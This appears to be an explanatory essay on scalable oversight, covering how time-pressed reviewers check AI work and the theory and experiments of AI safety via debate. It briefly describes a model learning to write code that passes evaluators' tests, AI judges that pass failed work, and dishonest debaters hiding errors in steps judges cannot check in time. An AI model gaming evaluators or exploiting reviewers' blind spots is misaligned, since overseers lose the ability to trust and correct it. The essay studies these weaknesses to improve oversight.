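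Today's models would probably answer most of these questions correctly on their own, leaving people to catch a few rare mistakes. *Flow-by-Flow* (2026) argues that this can make checking harder, because human inspectors are especially likely to miss rare faults. Even a perfect reviewer takes longer to find each fault when faults are rarer. At 54 seconds per item, finding one takes four and a half minutes on average if one output in five is wrong, and 90 minutes if one in a hundred is.

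### Changing the time limit

*Stuck on Suggestions* (Rosbach, Ammeling and colleagues, 2026) varied the time limit, whereas the earlier experiments gave everyone on a task the same one. In the study, 28 trained pathology experts estimated the percentage of tumour cells in 20 tissue images. They first worked alone, then repeated the task at least two weeks later with an AI's estimates. Each time, they judged half the images under time pressure.

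One way to measure how far advice moves a person is:

**weight of advice = (final estimate − first estimate) ÷ (AI's estimate − first estimate)**

Someone who first estimates 40%, sees the AI's estimate of 60% and settles on 50% has given the AI's advice a weight of 0.5. In a statistical model of the results, the AI's estimate influenced the final answer nearly as much as the expert's first estimate did, and its influence grew under time pressure.

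The AI improved the experts' estimates overall and reduced the harm that time pressure had done when they worked alone. But in about 7% of cases, an expert gave up a correct estimate for the AI's wrong one. Time pressure made the resulting errors larger, because hurried experts moved further towards the AI's number, but it didn't make them more frequent.

Other research on time pressure is less consistent. According to *Offloading Score* (2026), there is robust evidence that time pressure makes people rely more on external tools, but Rosbach and colleagues call the findings on automated systems mixed and cite one study in which people relied on automation less. In *Raising the Stakes* (2025), people who took longer over a decision were better at rejecting wrong AI advice, but they also rejected more correct advice. They chose how long to take, so part of this pattern may be due to people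 spending longer on harder cases.

The time needed to judge AI work also depends on how good the work is. The *Remote Labor Index* (2025) gives AI agents real freelance projects, and evaluators spend at most 20 minutes deciding whether each result is as good as a professional's. That was enough for most projects when the best agent succeeded on 2.5% of them, because poor work is often quick to reject. The researchers expected evaluation to take longer as the work improved. By November 2026, Anthropic had reported a score of 41.3% for Claude Fable 5.2, so many more results are now good enough to need careful evaluation.

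### Review of AI-written code

Managers in software companies seldom set a time limit for each review, but the growing volume of code can have the same effect. *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) examines a company whose technology chief told engineers to use AI to double the number of pull requests they merged. The study covers 196,212 pull requests from January 2024 to April 2026, by which time the company labelled about 90% of new ones as AI-authored.

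Pull requests rose to 3.1 times their early-2025 level, but the number of reviewers rose to only 1.5 times, so each reviewer had about twice as many to handle. The median pull request also grew, from 35 lines to 61. The share reviewed by a person fell from 89% to 68%, and the share on which a reviewer commented fell from about 39% to 21%. The share reviewed automatically by AI rose from 19% to 84%.

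If 21% of a volume 3.1 times as large received a written comment, reviewers as a group commented on about two-thirds more pull requests than before. Their effort still grew more slowly than the amount of code, and individual reviewers handled most of their extra load by approving changes without comment.

The share of changes that engineers later had to undo didn't rise, so perhaps many of the missing reviews would have found nothing. But He and colleagues warn that this measure misses many defects, incidents and maintenance problems, and that this company may be unusual because its conditions suit AI.

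*These Aren't the Reviews You're Looking For* (Duma, Wróblewski and colleagues, 2026) found that most AI-generated pull requests in open-source projects on the code-hosting site GitHub received no review, and that AI agents did most of the reviewing that took place. Reviewing AI code may also take people more work. *Who Pays the Review Cost?* (2026) cites an analysis of 278,790 review conversations in which reviewers went through 11.8% more rounds for AI-generated code than for human-written code. At their company, He and colleagues found no extra rounds, but AI-authored pull requests took about 20% longer to get from the first human review to merging.

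Distrust doesn't seem to make reviewers check more. *Plausible Is Not Enough* (2026) surveyed 239 practitioners. Most said they initially trusted AI-authored pull requests less than human-written ones, but they reported largely the same range of checks for both. Using an AI to do the checks introduces other errors. *When Evaluators of AI Agents Disagree* (2026) compared verdicts on AI agents' attempts at tasks, and found that an AI judge passed 39.9% of the attempts that people had failed but failed only 1.8% of those that people had passed. Reviewing code is a different task, but an AI reviewer with a similar bias towards approval would be a poor replacement for a missing human reviewer.

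Google DeepMind figures from October 2026 suggest that people remain heavily involved in some AI-assisted work. According to Huxiu's *AI 开始“自我改进”，我们真的完了……吗？* (2026), an article on a Chinese news site, AI was completing 91.3% of the company's code changes by September, but 88.1% of merge requests still needed a person to steer or contribute. The other 11.9% counted as fully autonomous because they took fewer than three rounds of human instruction. These figures measure how much people took part rather than how well they understood the result, since an engineer can send an agent five instructions without reading the code, or read every line of a change that needed only one.

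### Code that works before anyone understands it

Some programmers use the term *comprehension debt* for the gap between what a team understands about its code and what it needs to understand to maintain it. Much of this discussion is based on Ahmad's *Comprehension Debt in GenAI-Assisted Software Engineering Projects* (2026), a study of 621 diaries by 207 students. Some students had added AI-generated code to their projects without knowing why it worked, and discovered the gap when they had to change the code. *Judgment-Centred Software Engineering Education* (2026) points out that heavy use of AI doesn't have to create this debt if people test and explain what they accept, while a single obscure but critical component can create a lot of it.

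Professionals sometimes knowingly accept AI work before they understand it. Developers interviewed for *How Do Practitioners Build SE Agents?* (2026) described keeping code that ran and putting off understanding it to avoid losing momentum. Some later gave the bugs back to an AI to fix. Teams in *We Ran a Research Sprint With AI* (2026) also struggled to understand AI work under a deadline, and one said it had no time to take in the AI's results and make informed decisions about them.

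*The Comprehension Gap in LLM-Assisted Software Development* (Oertel, Klünder and Hebig, 2026) measured how much understanding people lose when they write code with AI, which diaries and interviews can't show. In the study, 35 students, academics and professional developers each wrote one short program alone and another with an AI chatbot. The researchers then planted errors in both programs and asked the participants to find them. On average, participants found 11% more of the errors in the code they had written alone and finished the search 20% faster.

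The difference is modest, and programs this short are easy to reread. Participants who relied heavily on the chatbot and engaged little with the task understood significantly less. The AI saved them time while writing the code, but whoever later checks or repairs it will have to spend some of that time understanding it.

### Allowing for what evaluators didn't notice

If hurried evaluators miss faults, developers might correct for this when training on the ratings. *Modeling Human Beliefs about AI Behavior for Scalable Oversight* (2025) proposes modelling what evaluators believed an AI had done. Evaluators rate an output based on what they think it is, but ordinary training treats the rating as a response to the actual output.

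Suppose an evaluator gives a program 5 points for passing its tests and deducts 20 for a security flaw. Ten flawed programs all pass their tests, but the evaluator notices the flaw in only one. That program scores −15 and the other nine score 5, for an average of 3. Programs without the flaw also score 5, so a system that treats the ratings as accurate would estimate the penalty for a security flaw at only 2 points. A system with a record of which flaw the evaluator noticed would exclude the other nine ratings and estimate the penalty at 20.

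This is only a partial remedy. If evaluators never notice a certain kind of flaw, their ratings don't show how much they would mind it. If the model of their beliefs is wrong, it may treat a considered approval as a failure to notice a flaw. Even with the right penalty, the training system needs another way to detect the flaw in a new program. The faults that evaluators miss can also change during training, as they did when the model in Wen and colleagues' experiment learned to write code that passed evaluators' tests. Correcting a rating also comes too late if the reviewer has already approved a harmful action.

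## How many human judgements does debate need?

A hurried reviewer has to find the faults in an AI's work as well as judge them. In debate, one AI system defends an answer, a second attacks it by looking for faults, and the judge considers only the point where they disagree. Theorists have shown that, by some measures, the judge then has to read or decide very little.

### One path through a tree of arguments

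Irving, Christiano and Amodei (2018), in *AI safety via debate*, proposed the method as a game with five steps:

1. Two AI systems receive the same question.
2. Each states an answer. The two answers may be the same.
3. The systems take turns making short statements, up to a fixed limit.
4. A human judge reads the exchange and decides which system gave the most true and useful information.
5. Training rewards the winner at the loser's expense, so each system learns to maximise its chance of winning.

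In the paper's example, someone asks where to go on holiday. One AI, Alice, answers Alaska, and the other, Bob, answers Bali. Bali sounds warmer, so a judge who stopped here would side with Bob. Alice then points out that the traveller's passport won't arrive in time for Bali, and Bob replies that an expedited passport takes only two weeks. The debate ends when one side has no reply it expects to change the judge's mind.

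The exchange leaves out nearly everything relevant to the choice, including Bali's beaches, Alaska's summers and every other destination. A complete case for an answer would be a tree, in which each claim has several possible objections and each objection several possible replies. A debate follows a single path through it. A debater who leaves that path loses, for instance by suddenly proposing Hawaii.

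The judge needs to see only one path through the tree because Bob chooses where to attack, and he could win by attacking any weak branch of Alice's case. If Bob picks his strongest objection and Alice still answers it, the judge has evidence that the other objections would have failed too. For example, finding the best of 1,000 destinations by comparing them in pairs takes 999 comparisons. In a debate, Alice names one destination and Bob names one the judge would like better, if there is one, so the judge makes only one comparison. Alice can be sure of winning only by naming the best destination.

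This reasoning assumes that Bob can find the weak branch and that the judge can recognise the weakness when they see it. Irving and colleagues' central claim is that "it is harder to lie than to refute a lie", but they said that whether this holds in a particular setting is an empirical question.

Debate can also settle questions that seem to require a long calculation. There are 78,498 prime numbers below one million, but suppose Alice says there are 78,500. Bob asks how many primes are below 500,000. Alice's figures for the two halves must add up to 78,500, so at least one is wrong, and Bob says which. They split that half in two and repeat the process. After about 20 rounds they disagree about a single number, and the judge checks whether it is prime. The judge does some addition and one primality test, instead of the million tests an unaided count would need.

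Irving and colleagues used the same idea to prove a general result about debates in which a polynomial-time program replaces the human judge and the debaters have unlimited computing power. With perfect play, such a debate can answer any question in PSPACE, the class of problems that a computer can solve with a polynomial amount of memory, even if it needs exponential time. If the judge instead checks a single AI's answer, with no opponent, it can only answer questions in NP, the class of problems whose solutions are quick to check. Complexity theorists believe that PSPACE is much larger than NP.

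They also ran a small experiment with images of handwritten digits. The judge was a model that saw only six pixels of each image. When those pixels were chosen at random, it identified 59.4% of the digits. In the debate, an honest player and a liar saw the whole image and took turns choosing which pixels to reveal. The honest player won on 88.9% of the images, even though the liar counted as winning if any of the nine wrong digits fooled the judge. The liar had to name a digit at the start, and without this rule the honest player won on only 74.4%. The judge had nothing new to learn, because it could already read pixels and the players could not fake them.

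Even short debates need a judge, and Irving and colleagues expected that there might not be enough human time to judge them all. They suggested training a model to predict people's verdicts, so that people would judge only a fraction of the debates. After training, an AI could answer the question without holding a debate.

### A constant number of human judgements

The 2018 proof assumes that debaters have unlimited computing power. This is a weakness because an honest debater might be able to win only by a search that no real computer could finish. *Scalable AI Safety via Doubly-Efficient Debate* (Brown-Cohen, Irving and Piliouras, 2024) presents debates in which the honest side needs little more computing power than solving the problem alone would require. The honest side can still win when its dishonest opponent has unlimited computing power.

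The theory treats a person as an *oracle*, which in complexity theory is a black box that answers any permitted question in a single step. The *human-judgement oracle* is the assumption that a person answers certain questions correctly with a small, fixed amount of effort. A *query* is one request for a human judgement.

In the simplest version, Alice writes out the entire argument for an answer, step by step. Bob names one step as wrong, and the judge checks only that step. If Alice's conclusion is false, at least one step must be wrong, and Bob can find it by redoing the work. The judge therefore makes one judgement whether the argument has a hundred steps or a million. Brown-Cohen and colleagues give the example of an AI that drafts contracts. People could train it by reading a small, fixed number of sentences from each contract, however long it was.

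The result assumes that Alice can produce a complete argument that people could check if they had enough time. Such an argument may not exist for everything a very capable system works out. The result also assumes that both debaters can predict human judgements very accurately, because Bob has to examine every step without asking a person about each one.

The theory needs a further assumption because people disagree. Suppose an AI reviews the research on whether caffeine helps students learn, and must leave out studies with clear methodological flaws. Alice says that three-quarters of people would find such a flaw in a particular study. If Bob objects, the judge puts the question to human raters, and Alice wins if the share who see a flaw is close enough to three-quarters. Small errors in many of these shares could add up, so the theory assumes that they cannot change the final conclusion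 much. A number K measures how much they can change it. If K is 1, shifting every share by one percentage point shifts the probability of the conclusion by less than one point.

The number of human judgements the protocol collects after an objection is:

**r = 192d<sup>2</sup> log 100, where d = 150K**

For K = 1, d is 150 and r is about 20 million. The value of r is so large because the judge has to detect an error of 1/600 in Alice's figure, or about 0.17 percentage points. An opinion poll of 1,000 people usually has a margin of error of about three points, and halving the margin takes four times as many people. At K = 10, the protocol would need two billion judgements.

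These figures come from one proof, and a computer-checked version of it uses different constants, so a practical system might need far fewer judgements. But "constant" in this theorem means only that the number of judgements does not grow as the argument gets longer. A team would need a great many to settle a contested question to this precision, though one is enough if everyone always gives the same answer.

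People make all these judgements during training. When the trained system is in use, Alice and Bob still debate, but no person takes part, and the user trusts Alice's answer unless Bob objects.

### Twenty queries for a million bits

A judge who decides only one thing still has to find it in the transcript. *Debate is efficient with your time* (Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues, 2026) measures how much the judge must read. It defines the *debate query complexity* of a yes-or-no question as the smallest number of bits a judge must inspect to be sure of reaching the right verdict when the honest debater plays well. Each query reads one bit of the debate or the original input, and is not a request for a human judgement.

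Their main technique is *cross-examination*, in which one debater writes out a whole computation and the other points to a single error. A small circuit shows how it works. Suppose a company has a rule for releasing a software update, and the rule depends on five facts, each of which is 1 if true and 0 if false:

| Fact | Value |
|---|---|
| a: the tests passed | 1 |
| b: a reviewer approved the update | 1 |
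| c: there is a backup | 0 |
| d: the update can be reversed | 1 |
| e: a manager has overridden the rule | 0 |

The circuit has four gates, each of which combines two values. Bob says correctly that the rule allows the release, so the last gate should be 1. Alice says that it doesn't, and has to write down a value for every gate:

| Gate | Rule | Correct value | Alice's value |
|---|---|---|---|
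| 1 | a AND b | 1 | 1 |
| 2 | c OR d | 1 | 0 |
| 3 | gate 1 AND gate 2 | 1 | 0 |
| 4 | gate 3 OR e | 1 | 0 |

Alice's values for gates 3 and 4 follow correctly from the values she wrote above them. But she had to get some gate wrong to reach a false answer, and Bob points to gate 2. The judge checks only that gate, which takes five bits: two to learn which of the four gates Bob means, one for Alice's value there, and two for the gate's inputs, c and d. Alice loses because she wrote 0, and 0 OR 1 is 1.

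For a circuit with any number of gates, the same procedure gives the bound:

**debate query complexity ≤ log<sub>2</sub>(number of gates) + 3**

The logarithm is the number of bits needed to name a gate, and the other three bits are for checking it. Cross-examination saves the judge no reading in the small example, where the judge could have read all five facts. But for a circuit with a million gates, the judge reads 20 bits to find the gate and three to check it.

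Brown-Cohen and colleagues say that an input of a million bits needs only about 20 queries. This figure comes most directly from a lower bound. Each bit the judge reads allows two choices of where to look next, so a judge who reads 19 bits can reach at most about 524,000 different places in the input. If the answer can depend on any of the million bits, the judge must be able to reach all of them, which takes at least 20 queries, since 2<sup>20</sup> is just over a million. Letting the judge look in random places lowers this minimum by at most three.

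The number needed can be somewhat higher. If the number of gates in the circuit is the square of the input's length, a trillion here, cross-examination takes 43 queries. Under the general theorem, every question in PSPACE needs a number of queries proportional to log n, where n is the input's length and the constant depends on the question. The theorem also allows a fixed piece of advice for each input length.

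This is still very little reading, but nearly all of it is needed just to find the alleged error. If a 20-bit location is given as a line number in a file, a person might read it in a second or two before starting to judge what is on the line. In the theorem, that judgement only requires comparing three bits, which takes no expertise.

The result also assumes debaters with unlimited computing power. Brown-Cohen and colleagues leave open what happens when the debaters' computing power is limited, and how many queries a debate needs when it also requires human judgement. They extend cross-examination to every question that debate can settle by having Alice write out each step of the judge's reasoning, so that Bob can point to a wrong one. This works when the judge is a program with a known circuit, but nobody can write out a person's judgement in that form.

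### When neither debater can find the mistake

In the prime-counting debate, Bob had to say which half of the range Alice had miscounted. A debater with unlimited computing power can always do so, but a real one may know that Alice is wrong but not where. An *obfuscated argument* is a long argument with a false conclusion in which neither debater can find the faulty step. The problem appeared in 2020, in experimental debates about physics.

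Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues illustrate obfuscation in *Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate* (2025) with a number that is the product of two very large secret primes. Alice claims that the number is prime. A fast test tells both debaters that this is false, but it doesn't reveal the factors, and widely used encryption depends on nobody being able to find the factors of such numbers. Alice divides the possible factors into ten ranges and claims that none of the ranges contains a factor. Bob has to pick a range where this is false, and can only guess. Alice divides that range into ten more, and so on for hundreds of rounds. At the end, the judge checks a single number, finds that it is not a factor, and awards the debate to Alice.

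More human time would not help here, because the judge did the final check perfectly. Doubly-efficient debate avoids the problem by making Alice write out the full argument in advance, including every step that a person would need to check. For software, this would mean documentation detailed enough to answer every plausible criticism of every piece of code. The debaters lose the advantage of a tree, where they only have to develop the branch in dispute.

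*Prover-estimator debate* keeps the tree but changes Bob's task. Alice, the prover, breaks a claim into sub-claims. Bob, the estimator, gives the probability that each sub-claim is true, and doesn't have to say which one is false. Alice then picks a sub-claim and says whether its probability is too high or too low. The debate continues on that sub-claim until the last round, when a human judgement replaces Bob's estimate. Alice's reward is proportional to the size of the errors she identifies.

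Suppose Alice makes ten sub-claims, and both debaters know that exactly one is false but not which. Bob gives each a 90% chance of being true. He can still be certain that Alice's overall conclusion is false, because it needs all ten to be true. Alice can object that 90% is too low for a sub-claim that happens to be true, but the error is only ten percentage points. If Alice obfuscates again in the next round, the error falls to about one point. Alice therefore gains very little from an argument whose fault nobody can find.

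A dishonest Bob could use the same trick against a correct argument. If all ten sub-claims are true, Bob can still give each a 90% chance of being true and insist that exactly one is false. Each estimate is only slightly wrong, but together they reverse the conclusion. The protocol has no way to distinguish this case from the obfuscated one, so it rejects both arguments.

Honest arguments must therefore be *stable*. The number ρ (rho) measures stability. If each sub-claim has a probability of at most ε of being wrong, the conclusion's probability of being wrong is at most ρ × ε. An argument that needs all ten of its sub-claims has ρ = 10. Code with many overlapping tests can have a lower ρ, because no single test decides whether the code works.

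Each run ends in a human judgement, but the amount of computation Bob needs grows quickly with the number of sub-claims in a round. For q sub-claims, the bound on Bob's work includes a factor of 2<sup>3q</sup>, which is about 33,000 for five sub-claims and more than a billion for ten. The guarantee against dishonest arguments holds on average over many questions but may fail for an individual one. A July 2026 revision of the paper corrected an error in its main theorem by changing the definition of stability.

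### Sampling sub-claims instead of finding the false one

*How to Have a Sensitive Debate* (Li, Xun and colleagues, 2026) gives a simpler protocol for the same class of stable arguments. Suppose Alice claims that most of the 99 published papers on a topic are correct and support some assumption, and says that 66 of them do. If most in fact do not, then at most 49 do, so at least 17 of her 66 must be bad. Without knowing which papers are bad, Bob can pick one of the 66 at random and have at least a 17 in 66 chance, or about one in four, of picking a bad one.

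*Fractional block sensitivity* extends this calculation to other kinds of argument. Bob gives each sub-claim a weight of zero or more. The weights in any set of errors that would reverse the conclusion must add up to at least 1:

**ρ = the smallest total weight that satisfies this condition**

In the example, Bob gives each of the 66 papers a weight of 1/17, so any 17 have a total weight of 1. The total for all 66 is 66/17, or about 3.9, which Li and colleagues round to 4. Bob then picks each sub-claim with a probability proportional to its weight, which gives him at least a 1 in ρ chance of picking a false one. ρ is equivalent to the stability number in prover-estimator debate.

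If Alice had claimed that only 50 of the 99 papers support the assumption, a single bad paper would reverse the majority. The sensitivity would be 50, and Bob could win by showing that the argument was too sensitive. An honest Alice has to find a less sensitive argument for a true claim, and some true claims may not have one.

Now suppose that each sub-claim breaks into 99 more, and each of those into another 99. There are 99<sup>3</sup>, or 970,299, sub-claims at the bottom, and a full search would check them all. With a sensitivity of 4 at every level, Bob follows a lie all the way down at least one time in 4<sup>3</sup>, or 64, so the search factor is 64. Each run ends with a person judging one sub-claim. In the worst case, 64 runs would catch a false claim once on average, and about 293 would catch it with 99% probability. In general, Li and colleagues' method needs about ρ<sup>d</sup>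 log n runs for a tree of depth d, where n is the length of the question.

Unlike prover-estimator debate, this protocol works for each individual question and makes honesty each debater's best strategy whatever the other does. Alice must still be able to answer every sub-claim she puts forward.

Li and colleagues also proved that no protocol can use far fewer human judgements if it treats human judgement as a black box. To be right with probability 1 − ε, Bob and the judge together need at least (1 − 2ε)ρ<sup>d</sup> queries to the human-judgement oracle if the sub-claims at the bottom are all different. In the example, 99% reliability requires at least roughly 60 queries.

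The lower bound does not mean that people have to answer all 60. Bob's queries count too, and Bob answers them by predicting what a person would say. Doubly-efficient debate could settle the same tree with one human judgement, but the debaters would have to work through all 970,299 sub-claims. Since the results count different people's and systems' effort, their numbers are not directly comparable:

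| Method | What the bound counts | Size | Other work required |
|---|---|---|---|
| Doubly-efficient debate | Human judgements per debate | One if people always agree, many more if they don't | Alice writes out the full argument and Bob checks it |
| Cross-examination | Bits the judge reads | 23 for a million gates | Alice computes every gate and Bob finds the error |
| Prover-estimator debate | Bob's computing compared with Alice's | Includes a factor of 2<sup>3q</sup> for q sub-claims | A person judges the last sub-claim of each run |
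| Fractional block sensitivity | Runs, each with one human judgement | About 64 in the example, times a factor for reliability | Alice answers all 99 sub-claims in each round |

*How to Avoid Debate* (2026) uses the same oracle but only one AI. For human judgement, this again requires a sturdy argument, meaning one whose conclusion still holds if a small fraction of the human answers are wrong. If the conclusion depended on every answer, the judge would have to check them all.

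### Ten minutes or 200 hours

All these results model human judgement as an oracle that answers in one step, whether the question is which version of a library a program uses or whether a new kind of encryption is secure. The theorems limit how many judgements a debate needs, so the total time is small only if each judgement is quick.

The assumption is often reasonable. In an example from work on prover-estimator debate, one AI writes a large code change and another reviews it. They argue about a function, then one call to a library, and finally which version of the library is running. The judge can look up the version without understanding the rest of the change.

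The 20 queries from the million-bit example show what happens when the assumption fails. Suppose, generously, that each query is a human judgement that takes 30 seconds, so the debate takes ten minutes of the judge's time. If one of the 20 depends on a concept that the judge doesn't know and that takes 200 hours to learn, the total rises to 200 hours and ten minutes, about 1,200 times as long. A better protocol that needed just the hard judgement would save only nine and a half minutes.

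In terms of the earlier inequality, debate theory limits the number of review times r<sub>i</sub> in the judge's total but leaves out the learning times L<sub>k</sub>. It assumes that a judge can learn what they need for any question on which a debate can end within some small time bound. That assumption doesn't follow from people's ability to learn any concept eventually.

As with reviews, learning takes less time per debate if debates keep ending on the same concepts, but a reviewer with 30 hours a week would still need almost seven weeks of learning before judging the first one.

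Random sampling makes it harder to give judges only questions that rely on concepts they already know. The 293 judgements in the example with 99 papers would take about two and a half hours at 30 seconds each. If one in a hundred required its own new concept, and each concept took 200 hours to learn, the judges should expect to learn about three, which would take 600 hours. That is four weeks of work for the team of five reviewers in the earlier example.

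A dishonest debater could also make time-consuming judgements more common. If Alice can choose where in an argument to hide a mistake, the best place is a step that the judge doesn't have time to understand. The theorems count that step the same as any other, so they don't show when a debate is heading towards it.

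## How much must a judge understand to settle one step of a debate?

The writer Rafael Harth has proposed a model of debate in which some steps are harder for the judge than others. Each statement s has a difficulty d(s), a positive number that depends on the person judging it.

In Harth's idealised version of debate, Alice answers a question and supports her answer with an *explanation*. This is a list of statements, the last of which says that the others together imply the answer, so anyone who rejects the answer must reject something on the list. Bob points to one statement, Alice explains that statement in the same way, and they continue until the debate ends. The judge then tries to verify only the statement they have reached:

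**difficulty of the debate = d(final statement)**

Alice wins if the judge can confirm the final statement. If the judge finds it false or can't tell, Bob wins. Harth assumes that both debaters are extremely capable, so Alice looks for the explanation whose hardest statement is as easy as possible, and Bob steers the debate toward that statement.

### A proof in seven claims

Harth illustrates the model with an exercise in linear algebra. An operator T on R<sup>7</sup> takes a list of seven real numbers, called a vector, and returns another such list, in a way that preserves addition and scaling. T<sup>2</sup> means applying T twice, and I is the operator that changes nothing. An operator is *nilpotent* if applying it enough times turns every vector into a list of zeros. The exercise is to prove that T<sup>2</sup> + T + I is not nilpotent for any T.

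The proof uses an *eigenvector*, which is a non-zero vector v that T only rescales. This means that Tv = λv for some number λ, called the *eigenvalue*. The table gives Harth's seven claims in slightly tidier notation. The times are invented and are for a judge who remembers school algebra but has never studied linear algebra.

| Claim | What the judge needs | Time |
|---|---|---|
| 1. T has a real eigenvalue λ, with an eigenvector v | To look up a theorem: every operator on a real space with an odd number of dimensions has an eigenvalue | 10 minutes |
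| 2. (T<sup>2</sup> + T + I)v = (λ<sup>2</sup> + λ + 1)v | To know what operators and eigenvectors are | 60 minutes |
| 3. λ<sup>2</sup> + λ + 1 = (λ + ½)<sup>2</sup> + ¾ | School algebra | 2 minutes |
| 4. Call this number α. Then α > 0 | School algebra | 2 minutes |
| 5. Claims 1 to 4 imply that (T<sup>2</sup> + T + I)v = αv, which is not zero | To be comfortable with equations | 3 minutes |
| 6. Claim 5 implies that applying T<sup>2</sup> + T + I to v k times gives α<sup>k</sup>v, which is never zero | Little more than school algebra | 2 minutes |
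| 7. Claims 1 to 6 imply that T<sup>2</sup> + T + I is not nilpotent | To know what "nilpotent" means | 60 minutes |

Half the claims in the proof take three minutes or less to check, and the average is about 20 minutes. But Bob chooses which claim to dispute, and if he wants to make the judge's work as hard as possible, he will choose claim 2 or claim 7. The judge then has to spend 60 minutes, the maximum for any claim, even though most of the proof is quick to check.

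Now suppose the judge has only ten minutes. If Bob disputes claim 2 and the judge can't confirm it in time, Alice loses under Harth's rule even though her proof is correct. An organisation could reverse the rule so that an unsure judge sides with Alice, but a dishonest Alice could then hide an error in claim 2 and win. So when a judge doesn't have time to understand a step, the rule for unsure judges determines whether the debate risks a false rejection or a false approval.

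Alice can improve her proof by rearranging it. Harth prefers a version with three claims at the top: T has an eigenvector v; there is some positive number α such that (T<sup>2</sup> + T + I)v = αv; and these two facts imply that the operator is not nilpotent. The judge then doesn't need to know how Alice found α unless Bob disputes that it exists. This hides a good deal of algebra, but the algebra wasn't what took the most time. The judge still has to understand nilpotence to assess the third claim, and a dispute about the second can still lead to eigenvectors.

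To lower the maximum, Alice has to break up the hour-long claims. For claim 2, she could give the judge the rules that T turns v into λv and that a number can always move outside T. Applying T twice then gives T(λv) = λ(Tv) = λ<sup>2</sup>v, which the judge can check as algebra without knowing what an operator does. If this takes 15 minutes, and a similar treatment of "nilpotent" takes no longer, the judge needs at most 15 minutes for the whole debate instead of 60.

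### Does following an argument need only a few skills?

Harth expects this kind of simplification to work widely. In formal logic, a small set of basic operations is enough to write out every proof, so a person who has mastered them can check any step of any proof. Harth concludes that following an argument on any subject may need only a bounded set of skills. The skills needed to find an argument have no such bound, which is one reason Harth is more hopeful about debate than about HCH, where people have to find the solution themselves.

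A judge can't acquire many new skills during a debate. Harth uses the term *cognitive primitives* for mental steps that a person performs immediately and cannot inspect or break down. For most people who remember school algebra, seeing that a squared number is never negative is a cognitive primitive. If every argument can end in steps the judge can already perform, the judge needs no new primitives, and the time needed to learn an unfamiliar subject could be close to zero.

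Debate also avoids the usual objection to spelling everything out, that the result is far too long to read. In the earlier example of 30 nested definitions, a debate that expands one definition per round reaches the original idea in 30 rounds, without anyone writing out the full expansion.

However, the judge may need to remember the earlier rounds. A reader of Harth's work tried to judge the last statement of an example debate about prime numbers and couldn't, because the debaters had defined one of its symbols two levels up. Harth conceded that later statements will tend to be harder, since they depend on more of the concepts introduced before them. If each of 30 rounds introduces a definition that takes two minutes to learn, and the final statement uses them all, the judge needs an hour to learn the definitions before starting on the statement.

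Harth argues that the judge need not face the entire problem, because Alice can use a concept without explaining most of it. For example, she might say that a function with two useful properties exists. If Bob accepts this, she never has to explain how to construct the function, which could take pages. How quickly the context grows therefore depends on what Bob disputes. Where an honest Bob would pursue a real mistake, a dishonest one may choose the branch with the most definitions.

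Formal logic is also a favourable case. It guarantees that people can check whether each step follows from the previous ones, but not whether the premises are true. Many arguments about AI systems also use concepts with no agreed definition. For example, the claim that a training method "rewards deception" doesn't reduce to a few symbols and rules, and two careful people might apply it differently. Harth's model avoids this problem by assuming that every statement has a definite meaning. It also leaves out debaters who manipulate the judge.

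When setting out these arguments, Harth put the chance that debate won't fail for fundamental reasons at about 80%, but noted that this figure was inflated because practical problems might stop debate first. Harth gave the idealised version a chance of working closer to 60%.

### Physics debates with ten minutes to decide

People had already tried debates about unfamiliar concepts. *Writeup*, a 2020 report by Barnes, Christiano and colleagues on experiments at OpenAI, describes debates in which people who understood a physics problem argued in front of judges who didn't. One debater defended the right answer and the other a wrong one. The researchers wanted judges to choose correctly more than 90% of the time, with at most ten minutes to read the debate and decide.

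This is a demanding target if some debates end on steps that the judge can't understand in time. Suppose a judge is right 95% of the time on steps they understand and guesses on the rest. If u is the share of debates that end on a step they understand:

**accuracy = 0.95u + 0.5(1 − u)**

Reaching 90% requires u to be at least 0.89, so at most about one debate in nine can end on a step the judge can't understand. A skilful opponent would try to end every debate on such a step.

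The questions came from *Thinking Physics*, a book of short but tricky problems. In one, an ice cube with a large air bubble inside it floats in water, and the reader has to say whether the water level rises, falls or stays the same when the ice melts. It stays the same, because floating ice displaces its own weight of water and the air weighs almost nothing. The team had also tried debates about a text that the judge couldn't see. They chose physics partly because its concepts were unfamiliar and confusing to judges, and they thought debate would have to overcome that difficulty.

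The early debates failed. Crowdworkers rushed, so the team switched to very able and motivated judges who could question the debaters and who spent about an hour on each debate. The results were still unreliable even though an hour was six times the target, so lack of time can't be the whole explanation. A dishonest debater could often avoid a question, pretend to misunderstand it or steer the discussion elsewhere, and judges lost track of which objections the debaters had answered.

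The team then made the debates more like Irving and colleagues' original proposal, with each round narrowing to one disputed claim. To be conservative, they let the dishonest debater choose which claim to pursue, so these debates test something close to the maximum difficulty in Harth's model. The new format exposed a problem with ambiguous wording. In another puzzle, a debater argued that when air escapes from a floating iceberg, "its displacement increases", so water spills over the edge of the tub. Displacement does increase for the ice alone, but not for the ice and air together. The debater used the first meaning when the opponent attacked one half of the argument and the second when the opponent attacked the other half.

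A physicist might notice the switch immediately. A judge who has only just learned what displacement is has to compare its two meanings across two parts of the argument, while each debater has 250 characters to explain what is going on. Barnes and colleagues expected the problem to get much worse with more complex concepts.

Their remedy was to let a debater question a copy of the opponent from an earlier point in the debate, before the opponent knew which meaning would be convenient. With human debaters, a teammate who has left the room can play the copy. The judge reads only the answers that a debater chooses to quote, so the questioning takes little of the judge's time. The team found this promising in several examples but gave no accuracy figures. The next problem they met was obfuscated arguments.

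### Debates about stories the judge hasn't read

Most later experiments used reading comprehension instead. In *Single-Turn Debate Does Not Help Humans Answer Hard Reading-Comprehension Questions* (Parrish, Trivedi and colleagues, 2022), writers who knew a long passage argued for a right and a wrong answer to a question about it. People who hadn't read the full passage then chose between the answers. The arguments didn't make them more accurate, but short extracts the writers had selected did.

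*Two-Turn Debate Doesn't Help Humans Answer Hard Reading Comprehension Questions* (2022), by the same team, added a round of counter-arguments because real debates include replies. Sixteen judges had five minutes per judgement and could look at the passage. With the extracts alone, they answered 74.8% of questions correctly and 17.5% wrongly, and declined to answer the rest. With the extracts, arguments and counter-arguments, they answered 72.2% correctly and 20.7% wrongly. The difference could be due to chance, but the debate clearly gave them no large advantage.

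The judges probably had little use for someone else's argument because they could search the passage themselves, with good extracts to guide them. Lack of time to read the arguments is an unlikely explanation. In a pilot study, these judges typically took 73 seconds over the first arguments, 56 seconds over the replies and about two minutes once they had the passage. The researchers set the five-minute limit to allow for this.

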